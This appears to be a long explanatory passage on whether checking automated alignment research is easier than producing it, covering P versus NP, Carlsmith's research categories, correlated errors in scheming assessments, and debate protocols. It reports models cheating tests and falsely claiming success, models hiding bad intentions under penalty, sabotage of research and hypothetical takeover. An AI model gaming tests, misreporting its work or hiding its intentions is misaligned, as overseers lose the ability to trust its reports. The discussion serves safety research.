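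Christiano has the stronger argument about software, because a successful attack settles the dispute. It is less clear what would settle a claim about how a future, more capable model will behave. A commenter also pointed out that people can confirm a reported bug but not a report that no bugs remain, a problem that Leike's AI assistants face too.

The two also disagreed about how often checking has to succeed. Wentworth said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried the death penalty. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, and that delegation needs only a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud.

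Whether that is enough depends on what happens to the sabotaged work that reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers independently catch each sabotaged result 30 per cent of the time. If a system submits ten of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent, and one discovery might be enough to end the arrangement. But if reviewers assess all ten, an average of seven will pass, and the chance that the first one passes is 70 per cent. Christiano's standard is reasonable if people have time to discover the sabotage before they rely on the results, but it is much less reassuring if the first bad result could determine how a company trains its most powerful system.

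### A proof with nothing in it

Another commenter thought that Wentworth gave too little weight to P ≠ NP. The same decision problem can have many proof systems, meaning rules for what counts as a proof and how to check one. In a particular proof system, checking may take more work than generating. But the commenter argued that if people can choose any sound and complete proof system, they never have to do more work to check than to generate.

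To see why, take a problem with a proof system, S₁, and a solver, A. Given an instance x, such as a formula that may or may not be satisfiable, A outputs a valid S₁ proof if one exists and "nope" if none does. Define a second proof system, S₂, in which every proof is the empty string. The S₂ verifier runs A on x, accepts if A outputs a proof, and rejects if A outputs "nope".

S₂ is sound because A outputs a proof only when x is a "yes", and complete because A finds a proof for every "yes". Checking in S₂ consists of running A, so it takes no longer than generating a proof in S₁. The same argument shows that every problem in P is also in NP. The commenter accepted that this part is trivial. The substantive claim of P ≠ NP is that, for some problems, some proof system makes checking fast but none makes generating fast.

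This is correct, but it doesn't refute Wentworth's example. The solver A must handle any instance it receives, whereas Wentworth's programmer chooses her own. No such A exists for the halting problem, because it would have to output "nope" for every program that runs forever.

The argument doesn't help someone who delegated a problem because she couldn't solve it. Using S₂ with a brute-force solver on the 60-variable formula, she would receive a blank page instead of a satisfying assignment and would have to repeat the whole search. If she could do that, she wouldn't have needed to delegate the problem. A faster solver would take less time, but she would still need to know that it was correct, because S₂ is sound only if A is. If A is an AI system she doesn't trust, running it again could repeat the original error or deception.

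### Which kind of checking delegation needs

Much of the disagreement in the thread comes from conflating three tasks that can differ greatly in difficulty: judging every instance of a problem, judging one given instance, and confirming an instance that someone built to be checkable.

| Task | Does this program halt? | Is this number a semiprime? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge every instance | Impossible | Possible, but no known method is fast for large numbers |
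| Judge one given instance | Easy for some programs, beyond anyone for others | Easy for small numbers, usually infeasible for very large ones without the factors |
| Confirm an instance built to be checkable | Easy if the program has no loops or recursive calls | Easy if the producer supplies the two primes |

Turing's theorem rules out only a general method that decides whether every program halts. As a commenter observed, for any single program, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" correctly answers whether it halts, though people may not know which. People can still recognise that a blank program halts.

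Delegating research mostly requires results that are designed to be checkable. People don't have to assess every possible alignment proposal, and they can tell an AI system to submit only work with evidence they can follow, so Wentworth's example doesn't show that delegation must fail. It does remove the support that P ≠ NP seemed to give, because the conjecture doesn't guarantee that useful alignment research exists in a checkable form, or that people are right when they think they have followed the evidence.

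The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy reaches a similar view from a more optimistic starting point, in a reply to a list of reasons to expect disaster from AI. She uses P ≠ NP to argue that an AI system could produce a plan that people can understand but would have taken far too long to find themselves. She adds that this alone doesn't save anyone, since the system could produce a deceitful plan instead.

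Deciding whether a particular model is safe to release is a different task. The model is a given instance that its developers didn't build to be easy to check. A record of how something was made can sometimes serve as a witness. If a fast procedure provably produces only semiprimes, for example, a checker can rerun it with the same random choices and confirm that the same number comes out. Developers could keep every random choice from a training run, and rerunning it might reproduce the model exactly. But that would show only how the model was made, because nobody has proved that the training procedure produces only safe models. The developers can reject the model and ask for one that is easier to check, but somebody has to know how to build it.

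## The case that alignment research has no written test of correctness

The halting problem and satisfiability each have an exact definition that fixes the right answer for every input, even where nobody can work that answer out. Complexity classes contain only problems defined this way. "Is this alignment proposal right?" isn't one, because nobody has written a rule that separates right proposals from wrong ones. This objection is more basic than the complaint that good alignment research may lack short evidence that it is right, because theorists can't ask how hard a rule is to apply until someone has written it.

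### A refrigerator and a formula

John Wentworth made a similar point in a comment under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, where he wrote that most real-world problems are outside NP. Suppose he wants to buy the refrigerator that is best for him according to his own long-term values. To put this problem in NP, he would have to write a Boolean circuit, a network of "and", "or" and "not" operations that acts as a verifier. The circuit would have to be satisfiable exactly when a given refrigerator was the best choice. He has no idea how to write one. Even a perfect physical simulation of himself inside the circuit wouldn't help, because his long-term values differ both from what he says he values and from what his choices reveal.

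Another commenter replied that people were using the word "problem" in two senses. #SAT, for example, is the problem of counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. Cook's four-clause formula is true under nine of its sixteen possible assignments. Listing those nine proves that there are at least nine, but a checker must also rule out the other seven. For larger formulas, most theorists doubt that a short written proof of the exact count always exists, but trying every assignment would eventually give the right count. For choosing a refrigerator, the commenter couldn't describe even a slow procedure.

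If a shopper could write a function that scored each refrigerator by how well it served her values, and a computer could evaluate it quickly, the problem would be in P, because the computer could score every refrigerator and pick the one with the highest score. All the difficulty lies in writing the function. Wentworth is right that choosing a refrigerator isn't in NP, but the amount of computation isn't the reason. Even a practical algorithm for every problem in NP wouldn't help the shopper until she had written the function.

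The same is true of a claim like "this recipe produces honest models". Someone would have to define honesty for a model and say which models and situations the claim covers before a fast algorithm for NP could search for a proof of it. Another commenter wrote that the trouble is "that we have no idea how to verify solution", rather than a shortage of computing power for checking solutions.

In Wentworth's other examples, the question is clear but there is too little information to answer it. In one, 100 workers each make a part of an expensive product that works only if every part does, and the company can't afford repeated tests. When the product fails at launch, the worker who built a backup connector can't tell whether she did her job correctly, since finding the faulty part would be a large project in itself. Similarly, someone who reads a medical paper can look for invented data or selective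 reporting, but can't tell from the paper alone whether its main result is right.

Some questions in alignment research may have a definite answer that nobody can learn in time, such as whether a model will deceive its developers next year. Others, such as whether a model is honest enough to release, have no definite answer until someone decides what would count as enough.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

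People can often judge whether an answer is correct without a written specification. Almost everyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write an exact rule for doing so. The lack of a rule matters much more when people's judgement is unreliable.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Davidsen Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI, builds on this difference. It uses an idea from a 2024 post by Leike that research tasks range from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them. Spotting the bus is also a fuzzy task by this definition.

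In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described fuzzy tasks as yes-or-no questions whose true answer exists but is usually inaccessible. One of his examples is whether an AI agent harmed someone during a long series of actions. He said developers could still pay people to answer most of these questions, but that this would eventually stop working.

Bowkis and colleagues further divide fuzzy tasks by how well people can supervise them. They call a fuzzy task hard to supervise if human judgement about it is systematically flawed, meaning that people's mistakes tend in the same direction instead of cancelling out. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, so asking more of them in 1880 would not have corrected the mistake.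 The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up.

Some tasks that look crisp also involve fuzzy judgements. In automated red teaming, one AI system tries to make another misbehave and reports how often it succeeds. The success rate may be precise, but the first system had to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read ambiguous transcripts and how to present the results. Leike has answered that most of these small judgements don't matter much. Bowkis and colleagues worry that they affect larger ones, such as whether the experiment was valid.

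### What can settle a piece of alignment research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. He calls the easiest kind to evaluate "number go up", because the main question is whether some exact measure improved. Much research on making AI systems more capable is of this kind, as is some alignment research, such as work to reduce how often a model cheats on its tasks.

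Normal science, as Carlsmith calls it, requires more judgement. A biologist's colleagues ask whether her experiment was well designed, whether her hypothesis fits the data and what to try next. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly good record of answering such questions, because they can run further experiments and, in mathematics, use formal methods. Progress is harder where those tools are weak, as it is for economists who can't run controlled experiments.

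He puts most experimental alignment research in this group and thinks it has unusual advantages. Alignment researchers can read and alter any part of a model and run experiments at computer speed, whereas neuroscientists have limited access to the brain.

Conceptual research deals with questions that neither experiments nor formal methods can settle in time. People have to think and argue about them, and they never see the answer. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements persist much longer than in the sciences. In alignment, he includes descriptions of how AI systems might become dangerous, overall strategies and proposals that nobody can yet test.

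Research counts as conceptual if no test exists when someone needs a verdict on it, however much original thought it took. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because physicists could test its predictions. Research can also change category. Some ideas about deceptive models began as pure argument and became testable when models improved.

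Several examples in the table below come from Carlsmith. Burns and colleagues trained a strong model on labels from a weak one and measured how much of the gap between the weak model's score and the score the strong model would get with correct labels it recovered. For example, if the weak model scores 60 and the strong model would score 80 with correct labels but scores 75 with the weak model's labels, it has recovered three-quarters of the gap. Baker and colleagues penalised a model for stating bad intentions in its written reasoning, and found that it kept cheating but hid its intentions. Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal steps by which a model reached its answers, then altered those steps to see whether the answers changed as expected.

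| Piece of work | What can settle it | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A formal proof that a method catches a defined kind of backdoor | A proof checker | Whether the definition covers the backdoors that matter |
| A better score for training strong models on weak labels | Running the code again on new data | Whether the score says much about people supervising superhuman systems |
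| A finding that penalties hide bad intentions without removing them | Repeating the experiment on other models | Why it happens and when to expect it |
| An account of the internal steps behind an answer | Altering the steps and watching the answer | Whether the account leaves out something important |
| An argument that training could produce a scheming model | Little, until a model shows signs of it | Whether the argument is sound |
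| A judgement that a method will still work on much stronger models | Nothing, before someone has to rely on it | Nearly everything |

A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that a theorem follows from a definition, but researchers still have to judge whether the definition matters. For example, Christiano and colleagues have tried to define mathematically when someone can defend a model against backdoors. Their work includes theorems, but Carlsmith lists it as conceptual research, presumably because much of its value depends on whether the definition captures the real danger.

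A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that he was underrating how much normal science depends on conceptual progress. This is a problem for the hope of training a good scientific AI system on experimental results alone, since the system would also need skills such as noticing when an experiment isn't measuring what it seems to. It is less of a problem for Carlsmith's categories, because a biologist may need a great deal of conceptual skill to devise a hypothesis that her colleagues can then test in a week.

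Carlsmith suggests automating the testable research first. Large numbers of AI systems working at the level of top human experts could run experiments on ways to supervise AI, tools for reading a model's internals and methods for detecting scheming. That would help people judge conceptual work by AI systems. He is cautiously optimistic that building the first such systems won't require major advances that nobody can test. But he grants that any safety case for them is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of the risk.

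### Measuring stand-ins for alignment

Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with that last step. When each AI agent helps people align its successor, the work leads to a safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor isn't scheming. The company deploys the successor if that probability is high enough.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that under this plan, even well-meaning agents could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, so that the company deploys a misaligned system believing it to be safe. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail, in which an early agent sabotages the research or everyone knows that nobody has found a way to align the next agent.

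Researchers want to know whether a powerful model will do something terrible when it has the chance, but they can't give it the chance and watch. They measure stand-ins instead, such as its answers on honesty tests, signals from inside the network, and how well their methods work on weaker models or on models deliberately trained to misbehave. For example, a classifier might catch 95 per cent of a model's lies in a test. Researchers then have to judge how much they can infer from that result about a different model in a different situation, and there is no written test for whether their judgment is correct.

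Capabilities researchers also rely on proxy tests, but they can usually make those tests more like the outcome they care about. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a 2026 post, Charlie Griffin compares three ways to train an AI system to make money. A developer could reward it for profits in a virtual trading account, for profits in a real account, or for raising the value of a company by any legal means. Each option is riskier and more informative than the last, and a reckless company could learn something even from the third. But for some alignment questions, safe tests may reveal little about what matters, and the test that would settle the question could be catastrophic.

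Human alignment researchers face the same difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI agents, partly because training on reviewers' verdicts tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent's early papers contain 100 mistakes, of which reviewers would notice 80. If training removes 72 of those 80 and none of the others, 28 mistakes remain, and reviewers would miss 20 of them. The research is more accurate, but the share of its mistakes that reviewers would miss has risen from a fifth to more than two-thirds.

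Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent may name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Agents can also produce more papers than reviewers have time to read properly. If agents invent the measures that later research tries to score well on, a flaw in one measure will affect all the work that relies on it. Eventually, agents' arguments may depend on concepts that people can't understand.

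Models already misreport difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily. The testers knew the tasks were impossible, so the figures don't show how often such errors go unnoticed when nobody knows the right answer.

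### Ten studies that share an assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every paper behind it is careful. Bowkis and colleagues describe an agent that writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming. All ten may assume the persona selection model, the theory that training picks out one of the human-like characters a model learned from text. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be misleading, so together they would be less reassuring than ten independent pieces of evidence.

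Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose researchers start at even odds that a new model schemes. Each study clears every honest model, but it also clears half of scheming ones. If n studies all clear the model, then by Bayes' rule

P(scheming) = m / (1 + m),

where m is the probability that a scheming model would pass all n studies. The formula is this simple because the odds start even and an honest model always passes.

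If the studies are independent, a scheming model has to be lucky ten times in a row. So m is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024, and the chance that the model is scheming falls from 50 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that all ten studies depend on one assumption, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false, and that if it is false they clear every model. A scheming model can now pass because the assumption is false, or because the assumption is true and the model was lucky ten times. This gives

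m = 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/1,024) ≈ 0.101,

so the chance that the model is scheming is about 9 per cent. Researchers who wrongly treated the studies as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 90.

| Studies that all clear the model | Chance of scheming if the studies are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
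| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

The shared assumption hardly affects the risk after one study, but it accounts for almost all the remaining risk after ten. More studies of the same kind cannot bring the risk below 9.1 per cent.

A false assumption does harm mainly because it makes the studies fail together. With a 10 per cent chance that the assumption is false, each study alone misses 55 per cent of scheming models instead of 50. If ten studies each missed 55 per cent independently, they would still lower the estimated chance of scheming to about 0.25 per cent.

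More varied evidence helps a lot. Suppose five studies depend on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption has an independent 10 per cent chance of being false. If all ten studies clear the model, the chance that it is scheming is about 1.6 per cent. Testing a shared assumption also helps. If all ten studies depended on a single assumption, and further research cut the chance that it is false from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the remaining risk would be about 1.1 per cent. Either approach would reduce the risk much more than running another hundred studies like the first ten.

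But that advice works only for assumptions somebody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues say errors might coincide because the agents share weights and training data, the human reviewers share biases, and the papers share methods and concepts. Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal the connection. For example, if someone tosses two coins and then places a third to show heads when the first two match and tails when they don't, any two of the coins look independent, but together they determine the third.

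The connections between papers can also change. Many papers might reasonably assume that a model can't steer its own training. If a new model learns to do this, those papers all fail together, and anyone who treated them as independent would be far too confident.

One remedy is to base the assessment on a few key papers, which makes the connections easier to follow. But if an agent chose the papers, people would have to trust its choice. Another remedy is to borrow Bayesian belief networks from safety engineering. These diagrams show which pieces of evidence depend on which others, so an engineer can calculate their combined weight. They would handle the ten-study example correctly if someone had included the shared assumption in the diagram.

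Leike agrees that such correlated errors are a worry. He expects a period when agents do more and more of the research but people still evaluate the important results, and can therefore notice recurring errors and change the agents' instructions. That should work for errors people can recognise, but it won't help if reviewers share the agents' mistaken assumptions.

### Writing the specification

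An obvious response to the lack of a written test of correctness is to write one. A commenter under Wentworth's post suggested requiring AI systems to supply proofs with their work. Another commenter compared this with the research agenda of David Dalrymple, known online as davidad. The general approach is now called guaranteed safe AI. Its supporters want a mathematical model of how a system's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a proof that the system will stay within the specification or that the chance of a breach is below some limit. An automatic checker would verify the proof.

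This would bring alignment much closer to the definition of NP. People could leave the hard work of finding the proof to an AI system they don't trust.

Wentworth objects that people may be unable to judge a proof's assumptions. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he imagines that an AI system gives him a formal proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for him. He still couldn't verify that claim, because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof's assumptions about them are correct. The same could happen with a proof that a model never harms anyone. The checker would confirm that the conclusion follows from a formal definition of harm, but people would still have to decide whether the definition was right.

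Wentworth sees a similar difficulty in ordinary software. Suppose he pays a contractor to write part of an app in C. Formal verification tools can in principle show that the code does what he wants and has no security holes. But he thinks stating what he wants in a formal language would take at least as much work as writing the code, and he may not understand what he wants well enough to state it at all. He also expects a good security specialist to distrust the tool's assumptions. For instance, a proof that a program keeps a password secret may assume that an attacker can't learn anything from how long the program takes to run.

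The model of the world raises the same problem on a larger scale. A proof about a model of the economy applies to the real economy only as far as the model is accurate, and judging its accuracy is a fuzzy task.

Formal specifications can still be useful despite these two objections. Engineers can write down, and often prove, that a robot arm never exceeds a set speed while a person is within reach, given a good model of the arm and its sensors. A specification may also forbid certain disasters without describing everything people value. Even for harder requirements, replacing thousands of pages of untrusted reasoning with ten pages of definitions could help. People would still have to judge those ten pages, but they could spend months on them and ask many experts to look for gaps. The approach looks strongest for narrow systems with a well-understood task. It offers much less help with an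 AI system that does research, because its job is to have ideas that nobody has specified.

An older proposal is to have a machine learn the specification from examples. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) accepts that some of what people want may have no simple, precise formal statement, but points out that machine learning handles other fuzzy concepts well. For example, nobody has written an exact rule for telling cats from dogs, yet a model can learn the difference from enough labelled pictures. The paper therefore assumes that a model can learn what users want accurately enough.

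That assumption is reasonable where people can supply good labels, as they can for pictures of cats, dogs and buses. For hard-to-supervise tasks, the labels contain the same systematic mistakes that make supervision difficult. For example, a model trained on the judgments of physicists in 1880 would have learned to endorse the mistaken theory of the aether.

### Good enough stand-ins and second tries

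Researchers could also do without a specification as long as the tests they use in its place remain informative. Bowkis and colleagues agree that this is easier with existing models, whose written reasoning often reveals bad intentions or which take obviously deceptive actions. With these models, researchers have a fair chance of detecting a method that makes a model look honest while leaving it dishonest. But Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the same tests will be as informative once models are more capable than the people testing them.

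Developers could hope that agents trained on tasks with reliable answers will also do well on tasks without them. For example, they might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns enough about models to design a better test. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the training reflects only what the existing tests measure. If those tests don't reliably detect dishonesty, predicting their results won't teach the agent to detect it either. To find out whether the agent had learned to design a better test, developers would need a way to judge that test, which they lacked to begin with.

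The alternative is to break a fuzzy task into smaller ones that people can judge more reliably, as in debate and related protocols. Bowkis and colleagues think this may help if the smaller judgements are easier, but they say existing protocols have no good way to combine those judgements when their errors are correlated.

A more general reply is that other sciences have the same difficulties and make progress anyway. Physicists eventually gave up the aether, for example. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* argues only that safety research isn't drastically different from research in other fields. Carlsmith also takes some comfort from the comparison. Companies that want AI systems to do biology or devise business strategies will also have to evaluate fuzzy work, and they have strong commercial reasons to get better at it. Some of what they learn should carry over to alignment.

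Bowkis and colleagues agree that repeated trial and error has corrected many mistakes that individual scientists couldn't see. They note that it works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where they are hard to verify. They expect it to fail in alignment when the mistake is an overly optimistic safety assessment, because a company would discover the mistake by deploying a misaligned system, and the consequences might leave no chance to correct it. Carlsmith likewise argues that researchers can start again if a flawed experiment ruins a training run, but may not be able to after a flawed safety case.

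The argument applies when researchers must rely for the first time on a conclusion about a system that could do irreversible harm. Before then, they have plenty of room for trial and error, since a wrong claim about a weak model does little damage and they can correct it the following month. How serious the problem is depends partly on how much the new system differs from the ones they have already tested. If each agent is only slightly more capable than the last, most of what people learned about the old one may still hold. But a long record of success may be poor evidence about an agent that has acquired a new ability, such as steering its own training.

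Some people go further and argue that experiments can't help with a superintelligence, because it could take over the world as soon as it existed. Carlsmith isn't convinced. He thinks such a system would be much easier to contain if researchers only examined its internals and didn't ask it to do anything. He also thinks testable research can provide a lot of the deep understanding people would need, as it did for rockets and nuclear reactors. But he considers it very possible that capabilities research is inherently easier to automate than alignment research, and he is very worried that the least cautious developers will press ahead.

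Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to practise on fuzzy tasks with known answers. Researchers could give an agent the notes, code and early results of a finished project that isn't in its training data, and compare its next steps with what the original team did and found. They could ask it to forecast groups of related events to see whether it allows for errors that tend to occur together. They could also have one group of agents hide mistakes in a collection of papers while another group helps people look for them. Each exercise would produce a score, but people would have to judge how far it applied to a safety assessment whose right answer nobody knew.

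## The case that interaction lets a weak checker verify strong systems

In the definition of NP, the verifier can only read the witness it receives. A person checking research can also ask the researcher questions she couldn't have prepared for, or pay a rival to look for her mistakes. In the 1980s, theorists began to work out how much a checker gains from these options, and it was far more than they had expected. Some alignment researchers hope to use these results to supervise AI systems whose work people could neither produce nor check by reading.

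### Questions with hidden answers

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a polynomial-time verifier that a claim is true. They exchange messages, and the verifier can toss coins to choose its questions. If the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier. If the claim is false, no prover, however clever or dishonest, can convince the verifier except with small probability.

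The coin tosses are essential. If the verifier chose its questions by a fixed rule, the prover could work them all out beforehand and send the whole conversation as one string. The verifier could check that string without further interaction, so the string would be a witness and the problem would be in NP.

One example uses graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs have the same structure if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six points and six lines, with two lines meeting at every point, but no renaming turns one into the other. Supplying the renaming is enough to show that two graphs match, but showing that they differ requires ruling out every possible renaming, and there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them for graphs with 20 points. Nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that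 two graphs differ.

According to the timeline in *Lecture Notes 22*, Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in 1987 that an interactive proof can do it. Each round works as follows:

1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs.
2. It renames the points of that graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover says which graph it came from, and the verifier rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

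If the graphs have different structures, a powerful enough prover always answers correctly. If they have the same structure, shuffled copies of one look exactly like shuffled copies of the other. The prover then can't tell how the coin landed, however much computing power it has, so it is right half the time. Its chance of answering correctly in all 20 rounds is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

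Someone who can't taste the difference between two wines can test a friend who says she can by pouring them out of her sight and asking which is which. He doesn't need her palate, because he knows which bottle he used. The method needs questions that the checker already knows the answer to, and that the prover could answer only if her claim were true. Researchers who plant mistakes in papers and see whether an AI reviewer finds them meet the first condition. But a good score shows that the reviewer is skilled, not that its verdict on some other paper is honest.

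### Turning a claim into arithmetic

For a while, it seemed that interaction might not help with much else. Then, on 13 December 1989, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed that a prover can convince a verifier of the exact number of solutions to a problem in NP. Less than two weeks later, Adi Shamir extended the method to all of PSPACE.

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. An algorithm can reuse memory, so it can try every possible witness in turn within that limit. PSPACE therefore contains NP and coNP, and most theorists think it is much larger than either. Shamir's theorem is usually written IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs.

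The central idea is to turn a logical claim into a claim about polynomials and then test it at random points. Take the formula

(a or b) and (not a or c),

which four of the eight possible assignments satisfy. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace the logic with arithmetic that gives the same results:

g(a, b, c) = (a + b − ab)(1 − a + ac).

Adding up g over all eight assignments gives 4, the number of assignments that satisfy the formula. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the number is 5. The verifier asks it to add up g over b and c only, leaving a as an unknown. The correct result is 2 + a − a², which equals 2 at a = 0 and 2 at a = 1. The prover can't send this, because the two values have to add up to the 5 it claimed. It might send 2 + 2a − a² instead.

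The verifier now picks a random value for a, such as 10, and asks the prover to defend its polynomial's value there. The polynomial commits the prover to −78, but the correct value is −88, so the prover has another false claim to defend, with one fewer variable. The verifier does the same with b and c. Once every variable has a number, the verifier can compute g directly and check the prover's last claim.

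The prover escapes detection only if the verifier happens to pick a value where the false polynomial equals the true one. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d values. If the verifier chooses at random from about a million values (the protocol does its arithmetic modulo a large prime), the prover in this example escapes at most about four times in a million. A lie about one assignment out of a billion billion would be very hard to find by trying assignments, but the polynomial form lets the verifier detect it at almost every value it could pick.

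This gives a way to confirm a "no" that may have no short written proof. The earlier formula with 60 variables and 250 clauses is unsatisfiable exactly when the sum is 0, so the prover claims that the sum is 0. After 60 rounds with a prime larger than 2⁶⁰, the verifier would have less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of accepting a false claim. The prover might need around 2⁶⁰ steps, but the verifier would not. Shamir's proof handles chains of "there is" and "for all" similarly, with extra steps to keep the degrees of the polynomials low.

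A verifier can question two provers who can't communicate and compare their answers, as detectives do with suspects in separate rooms. This lets it check claims about any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose witnesses may be exponentially long (MIP = NEXP).

At the end of Shamir's protocol, the verifier has to evaluate the polynomial at values like a = 10, which are neither true nor false, and it can do so because it has the formula. Nobody has a formula for a person's judgement, and the theorem can fail when the claim depends on answers from a source the verifier can only query. Alignment researchers therefore turned to another kind of interaction, which doesn't need this arithmetic.

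### Two debaters and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having them argue against each other. Two systems each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. One wins exactly when the other loses. Developers would train both by self-play, the method that produced superhuman Go programs.

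"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two debaters arguing over where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out of the question because the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, but the debaters show the judge only one branch, which here leaves out beaches, prices and Hawaii. If each debater picks the strongest reply at every turn, the judge can learn something about the whole tree from the outcome of that branch.

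The argument for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question. If the claim holds, debate also helps with a problem that Leike's AI assistants leave open, that people can confirm a reported bug but not a report that there are no bugs. When Bob can win by naming a bug and doesn't name one, that is evidence that there are none, provided he can find bugs and wants to win.

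To see how far this could go in principle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, and assumed that both debaters play perfectly. Alice wants H to accept, and Bob wants it to reject. If only Alice speaks, she wins when some statement x makes H accept, which is the definition of NP, with x as the witness. If only Bob speaks, Alice wins when H accepts whatever he says, which gives coNP.

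If Alice speaks and Bob replies, Alice wins when there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge H accepts x and y together. For example, they might debate whether a given circuit has a smaller equivalent, meaning one that produces the same output on every input. Alice proposes a smaller circuit, Bob names an input on which he claims the two differ, and the judge runs both on that input. Without Bob, the judge would have to try every input. Bob does that search instead, because he loses if he misses an input on which the circuits differ.

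Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all":

| Statements | Alice wins with perfect play if | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts the question unaided | P |
| 1 | there is an x that H accepts | NP |
| 2 | there is an x such that, for all y, H accepts | Second level of the polynomial hierarchy |
| 3 | there is an x such that, for all y, there is a z that makes H accept | Third level |
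| Polynomially many | the same pattern holds, with as many turns as the debate allows | PSPACE |

The polynomial hierarchy consists of the levels that debates with a fixed number of turns can reach. Theorists expect each level to contain problems that the one below does not, though if P equalled NP, the hierarchy would collapse into P. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate reaches PSPACE. It can't go further, because an algorithm with polynomial memory can work out who would win by playing through every possible debate, one at a time, and reusing the same memory.

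A single prover facing random questions also reaches PSPACE. *Lecture 14* (Barrington and Maciel, 2000) calls it surprising that a verifier who asks random questions can do as much as a clever opponent in a game of alternating moves. *IP, PH, and PSPACE* (Beame and Lowd, 2004) also calls it surprising that one prover can cover the whole polynomial hierarchy. Debate adds simplicity, because the judge only has to see how the game ends. H can therefore be anything that gives an answer, including a person.

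### A dispute over a million steps

A game can settle every problem in PSPACE, including some that take exponentially many steps to solve, because two debaters can repeatedly cut a very long calculation in half until they find a single point where they disagree.

Suppose that each step of a calculation squares a number, adds 1 and keeps the last nine digits. Alice and Bob agree on the starting number but disagree about the result after 1,048,576 steps. They proceed as follows:

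1. Alice states the number halfway through, after step 524,288.
2. Bob says whether he disputes the first half or the second.
3. Alice states the number halfway through the disputed half, Bob chooses again, and so on.

Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, 20 halvings leave one step. Suppose it is step 700,001, where Alice claims 41,207 became 698,016,580. The judge squares 41,207, adds 1 and gets 1,698,016,850. The last nine digits are 698,016,850, not 698,016,580, so Alice loses.

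If Alice's final number is wrong, at least one of the two halves contains a mistake, whatever midpoint she gives. An honest Bob can always choose that half, until only a single wrong step remains. If Alice's number is right, she states the true midpoint every time, and Bob is left disputing a correct step. A calculation of 2⁶⁰ steps would need only 60 halvings, and the judge would still check just one step.

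Irving and colleagues give a similar example, counting the primes below some limit. There are 78,498 below a million. If Alice claims more, she must have overstated the number either below 500,000 or above it, and Bob says which. They keep halving the disputed range until it contains one number. The judge only has to check that the parts add up at each step and, at the end, whether a single number is prime.

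Irving and colleagues stress that these results are analogies, since they don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude only that a weak judge needn't limit what a well-trained system can do. Their theorem supports this for idealised players.

### Debaters with limited computing power

Alice may have to carry out half of a 2⁶⁰-step calculation to state its midpoint. The 2018 theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so she can do this. Real systems have limits, and an honest one might run out of time while a dishonest one makes up something plausible.

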